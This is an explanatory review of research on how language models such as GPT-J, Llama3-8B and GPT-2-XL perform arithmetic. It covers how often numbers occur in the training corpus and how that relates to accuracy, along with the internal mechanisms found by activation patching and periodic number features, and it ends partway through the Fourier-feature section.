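# Arithmetic in language models: training-data frequency, internal mechanisms and errors on unseen numbers

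## How a language model answers a sum, and two ways to study it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. Its developers don't program it to add or multiply, but the trained model will often complete "23 + 18 =" with "41". Researchers disagree about how it does this, and they study the question in two ways. Some count how often each number occurs in the pretraining corpus and compare the counts with the model's accuracy, without examining its internals. Others trace which parts of the model produce the answer. Both kinds of work bear on the practical question of which numbers a model will fail on, and what happens with numbers that were rare in its training data or missing from it.

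This report covers answers that a model gives immediately after the equals sign. Writing out the steps or calling a calculator changes the task.

### From text to answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, trace the problem "226 - 68 =" through Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, or adjustable values. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. The tokens here are 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. Llama3-8B has a separate token for every whole number up to 999, so 226 is a single token. The token itself doesn't show that the number starts with a 2 or comes after 225, so any such information has to come from training.

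Each token then becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which the model revises layer by layer. The running vector at a token's position is the residual stream, and every layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $m_i^l$ is the output of its feed-forward part, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on one position at a time. The MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which fires on some inputs and then adds its own fixed pattern to the stream.

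In the first layer of Llama3-8B, MLP neurons add numerical detail to the operands, the numbers in the calculation. One neuron fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. The model predicts the next token from the last position, the equals sign, so attention heads, the units within an attention layer, have to carry the operands there. Three heads serve all four arithmetic operations. One copies the first operand to the last position, one the operator, and one the second operand. MLPs in the upper half of the model then combine this information. To find where the answer appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict it from the vectors at each layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

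After the final layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It prints the token with the highest logit, so the answer is 158 if that token scores higher than 157, 168 and every other candidate.

Both lines of research have examined GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. It is small and old by present standards, but its pretraining corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text called the Pile, is public, so anyone can count the numbers in it. Its MLPs also have a simple design that makes single neurons easier to interpret. The route through its 28 layers resembles the one in Llama3-8B. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, found the main activity at the last position, in the attention of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around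 layer 20. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described addition in more detail. They found that heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the operands to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn the result into logits.

GPT-J has fewer single-token numbers than Llama3-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark put the limit at 361 for numbers preceded by a space, while Nikankin and colleagues put it at 520. Larger numbers can split into several tokens, and all three studies use only single-token numbers.

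### Four procedures that would give 158

The simplest way for a model to answer a sum is recall. The corpus may have contained "226 - 68 = 158", and the model may have stored it during training. The number of problems to store grows quickly, since the whole numbers from 0 to 99 make 10,000 ordered addition problems and those from 0 to 999 make a million. If a model relies on recall, it should do much worse on rare operands, because few of the problems that contain them will have occurred in training. It should do no better than guessing on problems that never occurred there.

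A model could instead hold many partial rules, none of which yields the answer alone. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour results between 150 and 180, and another results that end in 8. Together they leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule that favours results between 140 and 160 leaves only 158. Nikankin and colleagues argue that models work this way, with single neurons as the rules. Rules that formed on common numbers would also cover rarer ones in the same range, so as numbers become rarer, accuracy should fall unevenly and less steeply than it would under recall. If one rule fires too weakly, the answer should be only partly wrong, such as 168, which has the wrong tens digit.

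A numerical algorithm would apply the same operation to every pair of operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose the "Clock" as a candidate. It works like a dial with a hundred positions: to add 23 and 18, the dial turns 23 steps, then 18 more, and ends at 41. With such an algorithm, the rarity of a pair would not itself cause errors, but the rarity of an operand could. If training has placed a rare number slightly wrong on the dial, every sum that includes it should be more prone to error.

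The last method is the column-by-column calculation that children learn. In the units column, 6 minus 8 needs a borrow and gives 8; the tens column needs another borrow and gives 5; the hundreds column gives 1. This method uses only the ten digits, which are all common, so how often 226 appears in the training data should make no difference. Errors should instead increase with the number of borrows or carries and the length of the operands. A model that reads 226 as one token would first have to recover its three digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one digit per token might work differently from the ones they studied.

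These predictions overlap. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, argue that a model with a proper grasp of multiplication should do about equally well on 23 and on 24, however often each occurs in the corpus. This holds for column calculation and for an algorithm that gets accurate inputs, but not for an algorithm that gets poor ones. A fall in accuracy on rare operands is therefore evidence against the column method but doesn't rule out the other three. A model may also mix procedures, and Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves say that the Clock could be one of several methods.

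### Rare numbers, unseen pairs and unseen numbers

"Numbers the model has not seen" can refer to three different tests.

A rare number is one that occurs in the corpus less often than others. In the Pile, for example, 23 is rarer than 24. Razeghi and colleagues drew their first operands from the 200 most frequent numbers, and even their "rare" ones occur millions of times. A weak result on 23 shows that models are less accurate on numbers they saw less often in training, but it doesn't show how they would do on numbers they never saw.

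An unseen pair is a new combination of numbers that the model has seen separately in training. Suppose a small model trains on 23 + 17 and 24 + 18 but never on 23 + 18 in either order. If it then answers 23 + 18 correctly, it can't be recalling that problem, but it could be using partial rules or an algorithm. It is hard to be sure that a pair is unseen in a large corpus. The developers of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, argued that memorised sums could hardly explain the model's accuracy because phrases of the form "NUM1 + NUM2 =" were scarce in its training data. Razeghi and colleagues reply that checking for exact phrases is too narrow, because accuracy rises even with the frequency of a single number.

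An unseen number is one that does not appear in the relevant training data. An experimenter may have withheld it, for example by removing every sum that contains 57. A number may also be unseen because it is so long, and a random forty-digit number almost certainly appears in no corpus. If 57 has its own token and the experimenter removes it from all of the training text, the model has had no chance to learn what that token stands for. A forty-digit number splits into familiar tokens, but the model has difficulty keeping so many of them in order.

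### What counting and intervention can establish

Counting requires only the training corpus and the model's answers. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and compared this with GPT-J's average accuracy over many problems with that number as the first operand. The method includes wrong answers as well as right ones, which matters for predicting failure, but it cannot show that frequency causes accuracy. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J has more trouble with larger operands even below 100, so size may explain part of any link between frequency and accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and recommend experiments that intervene in training.

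Studies of a model's internals do intervene, but only after the model has been trained. Researchers ablate a component by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and then check what the model gets wrong. The average is usually better, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Researchers also test a proposed circuit, a subset of components thought to do the task, by ablating everything outside it. When Nikankin and colleagues did this in Llama3-8B, the circuit kept 96% of the intact model's score for the correct answer, on a scale where a model with every component ablated scores zero.

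Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal state, and copies that state into a run on another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues copied states from "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =", for instance, and measured the effect with a formula that they adapted from Stolfo and colleagues. For this pair of prompts, it simplifies to

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158}}{q_{158}}\right) - 1$$

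Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives an answer before the patch, and $q$ is the probability after it. The original answer is 158, and 38 is the answer to the other prompt. If the patch changes nothing, both fractions are 1 and the score is zero. A component scores high if patching it shifts probability from 158 towards 38.

The choice of prompts determines what a patch can reveal. To test whether the late MLPs of GPT-J carry the operands or the result, Stolfo and colleagues also patched between problems with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. When the results differed, the late MLPs at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic measure. When the results were the same, their share fell to 4.4%, so these layers mainly carry information about the result.

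The direction of patching also matters. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that copying a corrupted state into a good run tests whether a component is necessary, while copying a good state into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose one head carries 226 to the last position and another carries 68. Corrupting either head ruins the answer, but if both operands are wrong, restoring one head does not correct it. If two heads both carry 68, corrupting only one does no damage, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Real models contain such backups; in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components restored about 70% of the effect that an ablation had removed.

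An intervention can also put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) documents cases in which using a different metric, or corrupting the prompt differently, changes the conclusion. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends combining patching with ablation and repeating both on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. Repeating them on new prompts matters for unseen numbers because a patching result holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it. Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, patched only on problems that the model already answered correctly. Their interventions can show how the model reaches correct answers, but predicting errors on unseen numbers requires a further assumption about how the same components behave on those numbers.

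### GPT-J's accuracy depends on the prompt and the range

Few-shot prompting means placing a few solved examples before the real question, without changing the model's parameters. A two-shot prompt for addition has two solved sums and then "Q: What is 23 plus 18? A:". Razeghi et al. and Stolfo et al. used such examples. Nikankin et al. left them out so that their circuit would not include components that only process the examples. This difference in prompting is partly why published figures for GPT-J's addition vary so widely.

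| Study | Prompt | Numbers | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razeghi and colleagues | Question, no examples | First operand below 100, second 1–50 | 1.6% |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Bare sum, no examples | Operands 0–300, single-token answers | 23% |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Six phrasings, two examples | Operands and result 1–300 | 69.3% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | "Output ONLY a number." and the sum, no examples | Operands 0–99 | 80.5% |
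| Razeghi and colleagues | Question, two examples | First operand below 100, second 1–50 | 88.2% |

The lowest and highest figures come from the same numbers and the same question. Two solved examples can hardly teach a model to add, and more examples help little (91.4% with four, 88.6% with sixteen). The examples more likely show the model the format, so that it continues with a bare number rather than other text. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results support this reading. Their one-line instruction worked much better than the bare sum, and even with it some of GPT-J's failures were not numbers.

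The range of numbers also matters, but the table does not separate its effect from that of the prompt. The gap between 88.2% and 23% therefore does not measure how accuracy changes as numbers get larger or rarer. Measuring that requires keeping the prompt the same while changing the numbers. The multiplication figures, both from prompts with two examples, need the same caution because their ranges differ. Razeghi and colleagues report 35.9% on products up to 4,950, while Stolfo and colleagues report 82.8% on products up to 300.

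## Counting numbers in the training text of GPT-J

Razeghi and colleagues compared GPT-J's accuracy on common and less common numbers by changing only the numbers in the prompt. The differences were large, especially in multiplication. With two examples in the prompt, the model is more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, the rarer number. The cause of these differences is less clear.

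### Counting terms in the Pile

To count the numbers, Razeghi and colleagues split the text of the Pile at white space and tallied every whole number of up to six digits. The tally ignores what a number is used for, so a 24 in a date or a price counts as much as a 24 in a multiplication. They also counted how often two terms of a problem occur within five words of each other. For 23 × 18 = 414, with $x_1$ = 23, $x_2$ = 18 and $y$ = 414, this gives three frequencies:

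- $\omega_{\{x_1\}}$, the number of times that 23 occurs
- $\omega_{\{x_1,x_2\}}$, the number of times that 23 and 18 occur close together
- $\omega_{\{x_1,y\}}$, the number of times that 23 and 414 occur close together

The two terms count in either order, with or without a multiplication sign between them. A phrase such as "18 of the 23 patients" therefore raises the counts for both 23 × 18 and 23 + 18.

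Each operation has 5,000 test problems, which pair each of 100 first operands with every second operand from 1 to 50. Before each question, the prompt contains 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved problems from the same set. Because the choice of examples can affect the result, the researchers drew them at random five times and averaged the scores.

Razeghi and colleagues limited the first operands to frequent numbers because they expected the model to have reliable internal representations of them. The experiment therefore compares common numbers with very common ones, and a trend among numbers that occur millions of times may not hold for numbers that occur a thousand times or never.

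### The performance gap

The performance gap reduces the relation between frequency and accuracy to one number:

$$\Delta(\Omega) = \mathrm{Acc}(\Omega_{>90\%}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\Omega_{<10\%})$$

$\Omega$ is a list of terms, each with its frequency and the model's average accuracy on the problems that contain it. $\Omega_{>90\%}$ is the most frequent tenth of the list and $\Omega_{<10\%}$ the least frequent tenth. Suppose a study had only ten first operands, with fifty problems each, and these invented results:

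| First operand | Occurrences (millions) | Correct answers out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 48 | 96% |
| 10 | 70 | 49 | 98% |
| 5 | 60 | 44 | 88% |
| 20 | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| 24 | 25 | 21 | 42% |
| 50 | 22 | 38 | 76% |
| 37 | 9 | 11 | 22% |
| 68 | 8 | 9 | 18% |
| 73 | 6 | 10 | 20% |
| 87 | 5 | 8 | 16% |

This list has ten operands, so the top and bottom tenths contain one operand each. Accuracy is 96% for the most frequent operand, 2, and 16% for the least frequent, 87, so the gap is 80 points. The other eight operands don't affect the gap. In the real study, the gap by first operand compares the ten most frequent numbers with the ten least frequent. For pairs of terms, the individual problems are ranked instead, so each tenth holds roughly 500 of them.

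### GPT-J on multiplication and addition

GPT-J has a positive gap on both operations, whichever frequency Razeghi and colleagues used to rank the problems:

| Operation | Examples in prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by first operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
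| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

The gaps in multiplication are close to the maximum of 100 points. With two examples, GPT-J's accuracy is 77.6 points higher for the most frequent tenth of first operands than for the least frequent tenth. Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, so it is at most 22.4% for the least frequent tenth and at least 77.6% for the most frequent. When problems are ranked by how often the first operand and the answer occur together, the gap is 89.9 points, and the limits are 10.1% and 89.9%.

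A small gap can still be informative when the model answers few problems correctly. Without examples, GPT-J answers about 80 of the 5,000 additions correctly. A gap of 8.4 points means at least 42 of those correct answers come from the 500 problems with the most frequent first operands.

In a harder version of both tasks, Razeghi and colleagues replaced "times" and "plus" with the sign #, so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples. With sixteen examples, its accuracy was 11.0% on multiplication and 26.2% on addition. As the number of examples rose from two to sixteen, the accuracy gap between problems with common and rare first operands grew from 14.1 to 39.6 percentage points in multiplication and from 18.1 to 38.5 in addition. The researchers interpret this growth as a further sign that the model follows patterns in its pretraining data.

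The growth in the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because low average accuracy limits how large the gap can be. With two examples, GPT-J solved 3.1% of the disguised multiplications. Even if every correct answer had fallen in the most frequent tenth, accuracy there would have been 31%, and the gap could have been at most 31 points. Some of the later growth may come from the model getting more problems right. In ordinary multiplication, where accuracy is much higher, the gap by first operand is slightly smaller with sixteen examples than with two.

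### Unit conversions and smaller models

The study also includes seven conversions between units of time, with questions such as "What is 24 hours in minutes?". Razeghi and colleagues expected these to be easier than general multiplication because the second operand is always the same. Each cell in the table below gives GPT-J's accuracy and then its gap, with problems ranked by how often the number and the first unit occur together.

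| Conversion | 2 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 / 62.5 | 49.9 / 72.1 | 58.4 / 82.7 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 / 58.0 | 36.3 / 74.6 | 42.8 / 80.1 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 / 28.9 | 31.0 / 59.1 | 43.3 / 62.8 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 / 43.5 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 28.0 / 22.1 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 / 8.5 | 80.9 / 33.8 | 84.5 / 43.4 |
| Years to months | 21.8 / 58.0 | 45.4 / 55.0 | 56.7 / 58.7 |
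| Decades to years | 76.5 / 38.8 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

Individual results for unit conversions are less reliable than those for arithmetic because each conversion has at most 100 problems, so a tenth of them is at most ten. For weeks to days, the gap falls from 70.6 to 22.1 points when the number of examples increases from eight to sixteen, although accuracy hardly changes.

Converting decades to years is the exception. The gap is 38.8 points with two examples, 2.9 with four and zero with eight. A gap must disappear when a model gets nearly everything right, and GPT-J reaches 99.6% on this conversion, which it does on no other. Razeghi and colleagues point out that the model only has to copy the number and append a 0, a rule that works for every number however often it occurs in the Pile. They also allow that frequency may still matter here in a way their counts did not capture.

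The researchers repeated the arithmetic tests, with two and eight examples, on two smaller models trained on the Pile, GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Both were less accurate than GPT-J, and their correct answers were again concentrated on frequent numbers. The accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers was much smaller than in GPT-J, but here too, a model that fails on nearly every problem cannot show a large gap.

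### Is it memorisation?

Razeghi and colleagues take a large gap as a sign that a model does not generalise properly beyond its training data, and suggest memorisation as a plausible explanation.

The gaps that include the answer seem to support this. GPT-J can only store a product if the operand and the answer occurred together, and ranking multiplications by how often they did gives the largest gap, 89.9 points, compared with 79.3 when ranking by the frequency of the two operands. But the answers also differ in length. GPT-J has to write larger products in several tokens and can make an error at each one. Small products are easier to write and probably also appear most often near their operands.

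Addition offers a partial check on whether answer length inflates the gap in multiplication, because no sum in the test exceeds 149 and every answer fits in one token. If answer length does inflate the gap, taking the answer into account should raise the gap less in addition. With two examples, it raises the gap by 0.2 points in addition and 10.6 in multiplication. With sixteen examples, the increases are much closer, at 3.7 and 4.9 points, so answer length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

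The accuracy gap between common and rare first operands fits recall less well. Most occurrences of 23 have nothing to do with multiplication, so a model that stores products would learn nothing from them. Many of them could still help a model learn what 23 stands for, perhaps by building up the periodic number features that other researchers have found inside GPT-J. The link between accuracy and the frequency of a single number therefore fits calculation from poorly learned inputs at least as well as it fits recall.

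That explanation also has a difficulty. Additions and multiplications use the same operands, so 23 is equally rare in both. If GPT-J does at least as well as its average on the most frequent tenth of first operands, it still gets at least 71.4% of the sums right for the least frequent tenth. For the same numbers, it gets at most 22.4% of the products right. GPT-J evidently represents these numbers well enough to add most of them correctly. Either multiplication requires a more exact representation, or it fails for another reason. For instance, the model might compute sums but rely on stored products.

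### Small and round numbers

Frequency might also have little to do with the errors, because common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), citing a 1992 study by Dehaene and Mehler, notes that round numbers occur disproportionately often in language.

Razeghi and colleagues control for the second operand by pairing every first operand with the same fifty numbers, but they do not control for the answer. When the first operand is 5, none of the fifty products has more than three digits, while 39 of the fifty have four digits when it is 87.

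Carries are another source of difficulty. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small language models on multiplication, including all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. The models were correct more often on products without a carry, such as 40 × 22, than on products with several, such as 99 × 55. Round operands produce fewer carries, so this difficulty also mainly affects the less frequent numbers.

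Digit counts can predict much of a model's accuracy at multiplication without any counts from the training text. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) defines the load of a multiplication as the total number of digits in the operands times the number of non-zero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, and that of 47 × 60 is 4 × 3 = 12. Across models from several developers, accuracy fell steeply as load rose, and load explained more than half of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$ > 0.5).

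This doesn't show that load explains GPT-J's errors. Balter and colleagues included much longer numbers, with loads above 100, whereas the load of two two-digit operands never exceeds 16. Load is also lower for numbers that contain zeros, which are common in text, so some of its success may come from frequency. Load and frequency are so closely linked that some researchers don't try to separate them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), for example, introduces a measure that adds up the logarithms of the numbers in a question, on the grounds that larger numbers split into more tokens and probably occur less often in training data.

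Separating the effect of frequency from that of other properties would require comparing numbers that differ in frequency but match in length, trailing zeros, carries and the number of tokens in the answer. The numbers 23 and 24 are a close match, since both have two digits and neither is round. If anything, 24 should be harder. Nine of its fifty products have four digits, against seven for 23, and a 4 in the units column causes a carry with seven of the ten digits, against six for a 3. GPT-J is nevertheless far more accurate on 24, which suggests that size and answer length don't fully explain its accuracy. But this is only one pair, and 24 is also even and has more divisors than 23. A regression over all hundred first operands that included these properties alongside frequency would give a better estimate.

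### Later counts on open corpora

The closest replication comes from Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*. Pythia is a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training. For every checkpoint they counted how often each number had occurred in the text that the model had read so far, and then ran the arithmetic test with the same range of operands and the same prompts. The models in this test had trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. With four examples, their performance gaps in multiplication by first operand were:

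| Model size (parameters) | Gap after 13,000 training steps | Gap after 65,000 steps | Gap after 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 12.6 | 34.4 | 66.0 |
| 12 billion | 13.2 | 47.0 | 75.6 |

The largest model ends up close to GPT-J, whose gap with four examples is 70.8 points. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the link between frequency and accuracy emerges only in larger models, since the small ones rarely answer correctly at any frequency. Like GPT-Neo, the small models get too few answers right to have a large gap.

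The widening gap shows that the larger models learned to multiply with frequent numbers first and had not caught up on the others by the end of training. All the models share one training set and a similar design, so Biderman and colleagues could rule out differences between models as an explanation. But the gap does not show that frequency was the reason, because 2 is easier to multiply by than 87 at every checkpoint.

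The same team demonstrated a method that could settle the question. To study gender bias, they went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the rest of the training on the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, so any difference in the final model had to come from that change. A similar experiment could add ordinary text containing 23 and test whether multiplication by 23 improves. Some researchers have withheld a number altogether, as in *Nothing from Something* (2026), which tests whether models can generalise to zero.

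No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the operand counts on a newer open corpus. One difficulty is finding a suitable model. The small models that Bolton and colleagues tested make many mistakes (Qwen3.5-2B scored 66.6% on products of one- and two-digit numbers), but their developers have not published the training text. Olmo 3 has a public corpus, but *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that its accuracy with two-digit operands is between 97.7% and 99.6%, which leaves almost no room for a gap between common and rare numbers. Those scores may also include answers with written-out steps. A new test would probably need longer numbers and a prompt requiring an immediate answer.

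Recent frequency research on open corpora has mostly asked other questions. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the open model OLMo-7B to study factual relations, such as which band a singer belongs to. Closer to arithmetic, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, counted single digits in the 22.4-terabyte corpus behind the OLMo 2 models. Small digits were much more common than large ones, in line with Benford's law, which gives the probability that a number begins with the digit $d$:

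$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

By this formula, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Shao and colleagues built a set of problems whose correct answers contain all ten digits equally often, and gave it to six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1s often made up more than 12% of the digits, compared with an even share of 10%. The skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer.

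None of the six models was trained on the corpus that the researchers counted, so the comparison assumes that other web text has a similar mix of digits. However, when the researchers removed a small set of neurons that strongly favour particular digits, the bias weakened and some wrong answers became correct. Frequency may therefore affect how a model writes an answer as well as how it handles the operands. This could also contribute to GPT-J's gaps, since a common answer would have an advantage whatever the operands were.

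### Common and rare tasks with the same numbers

Another way to rule out easy numbers is to keep the numbers and change the task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that a system trained to predict the next word should do better on tasks that are common in its training text, even when a rarer task is no harder. Among other tests, they asked the OpenAI models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to apply two formulas to a given number:

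$$f(x) = \tfrac{9}{5}x + 32 \qquad\qquad g(x) = \tfrac{7}{5}x + 31$$

The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common in text, while (7/5)x + 31 is rare and has no special use. Both require the same two operations, multiplying by a fraction and adding a number. On the same inputs, GPT-4 got 33% right with the common formula and 0% with the rare one. For an input of 328, it correctly answered 622.4 with the common formula. With the rare one, it answered 457.6, although the correct result is 490.2 and the multiplication alone gives 459.2.

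The two formulas give different outputs for the same inputs, so the common formula might have had easier answers. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues ran a second version with different inputs but the same correct outputs. In this version, GPT-3.5 scored 60% on the common formula and 1% on the rare one, and GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%.

This is a cleaner comparison than the performance gap, because easy operands cannot explain the first result and easy answers cannot explain the second. But it varies the frequency of the task, not of the operand. A model could handle 328 well in common calculations and still fail to apply an unfamiliar formula to it, so the result does not directly show whether GPT-J fails on 23 because 23 is rarer than 24. It also leaves the role of recall open, because texts for international readers often give a temperature in both units, and GPT-4 may have stored some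 of those pairs.

Two further tests in the paper help separate frequency from difficulty. One uses a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and 2% with a shift of 2. If larger shifts were simply harder, the score for 2 should lie between the others. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a public collection of web text, and GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of sentences with those three and less than 3% with any other. The match with frequency isn't perfect, since GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common.

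In the other test, GPT-4 sorted lists of words and numbers. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. C4 mentions ascending and descending order a similar number of times, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

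One example in the paper does vary how common a number is. GPT-4 answered 30 both when it had to count 30 letters and when it had to count 29. McCoy and colleagues note that 30 is much more frequent in text than 29. The number in this example is the answer, not an operand. Because 30 is also round, the example has the same confound as the counts for GPT-J.

A year later the team repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem in hidden steps before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks, including the linear formulas. The model was so accurate that the tests may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1-preview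 again did better in alphabetical than in reverse order. Its scores on common and rare ciphers also differed again when the hidden message was an unlikely piece of text.

The number of tokens o1-preview used before answering is a second measure of difficulty. On ciphers and acronyms, it used far more tokens for the rare version, even where its accuracy was nearly the same on both. It used almost the same number for both versions of the linear formulas. Working in steps may help with the formulas because it breaks an unfamiliar formula into familiar multiplications and additions.

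## Periodic number features in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, adds numbers such as 15 and 93. They found that the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall at regular intervals, such as every two, five or ten numbers. They call the internal features behind this pattern Fourier features, after the mathematical method of writing a curve as a sum of waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found similar features in GPT-J and based their Clock procedure on them. Both studies also compare the mechanism with the models' wrong answers.

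### How GPT-2-XL learned to add

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (trained it further) to add two numbers from 0 to 260. They chose this limit because the model has single tokens only for numbers up to 520, the largest possible sum. Each problem used one of five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93." They used 80% of the problems for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. GPT-2-XL answered 99.74% of the test problems correctly, missing about nine of 3,420.

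The test pairs were not in the fine-tuning data, but each of the 261 numbers must have appeared in roughly 200 training problems. The size of the dataset matches one problem for every pair of numbers regardless of order, so a model tested on 15 + 93 had probably not been trained on 93 + 15 either. The result therefore shows that GPT-2-XL can add pairs it was not fine-tuned on, but it does not show what the model would do with a number missing from all of its training data.

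Zhou and colleagues tracked how the answer develops using the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. It then becomes exact over the following layers. They argue that if the model were looking up a stored sum, the correct answer would appear at one particular layer.

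### Logits as a sum of waves

Applying the same method to the output of a single attention or MLP layer shows which answers that layer promotes. For 15 + 93, many layers raise the logits of all numbers around 108. Others raise the logits of numbers at regular intervals across the whole range. For instance, the MLP in layer 33 promotes even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 has a pattern that repeats every five and every ten numbers.

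Fourier analysis separates these patterns. It rewrites the logits for the numbers from 0 to 520 as a constant plus 260 waves:

$$\mathcal{L}(n) = c + \sum_{k=1}^{260} A_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{520}\,(n - d_k)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(n)$ is the logit of the number $n$, $A_k$ is the height of wave $k$, and $d_k$ is a number at which that wave peaks. Wave $k$ has a period of $520/k$ numbers. Any set of logits can be written this way, so the formula alone is not evidence of how the model works. Only a few of the short-period waves are large, and their periods are about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five, so it carries the same kind of information as one of period 5.) The MLP layers also produce some large waves with much longer periods.

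In the example, a slow wave gives high scores to numbers near 108. A wave of period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, one of period 5 raises those of numbers that end in 3 or 8, and one of period 10 raises those of numbers that end in 8. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the five largest waves in the model's final logits for this problem already peaks at 108.

A simplified version shows why both kinds of wave are useful. Suppose that there are four waves, all of height 1 and all with a peak at 108. They give these scores:

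| Candidate | Period 520 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.993 |
| 103 | 0.998 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.002 |
| 107 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −1 | 1.118 |
| **108** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4.000** |
| 110 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | 1.500 |
| 118 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.993 |
| 208 | 0.355 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.355 |

The slow wave gives 107 and 108 nearly the same score, but the fast waves separate them clearly. The fast waves give the same score to 98, 108 and 118, so only the slow wave distinguishes those three.

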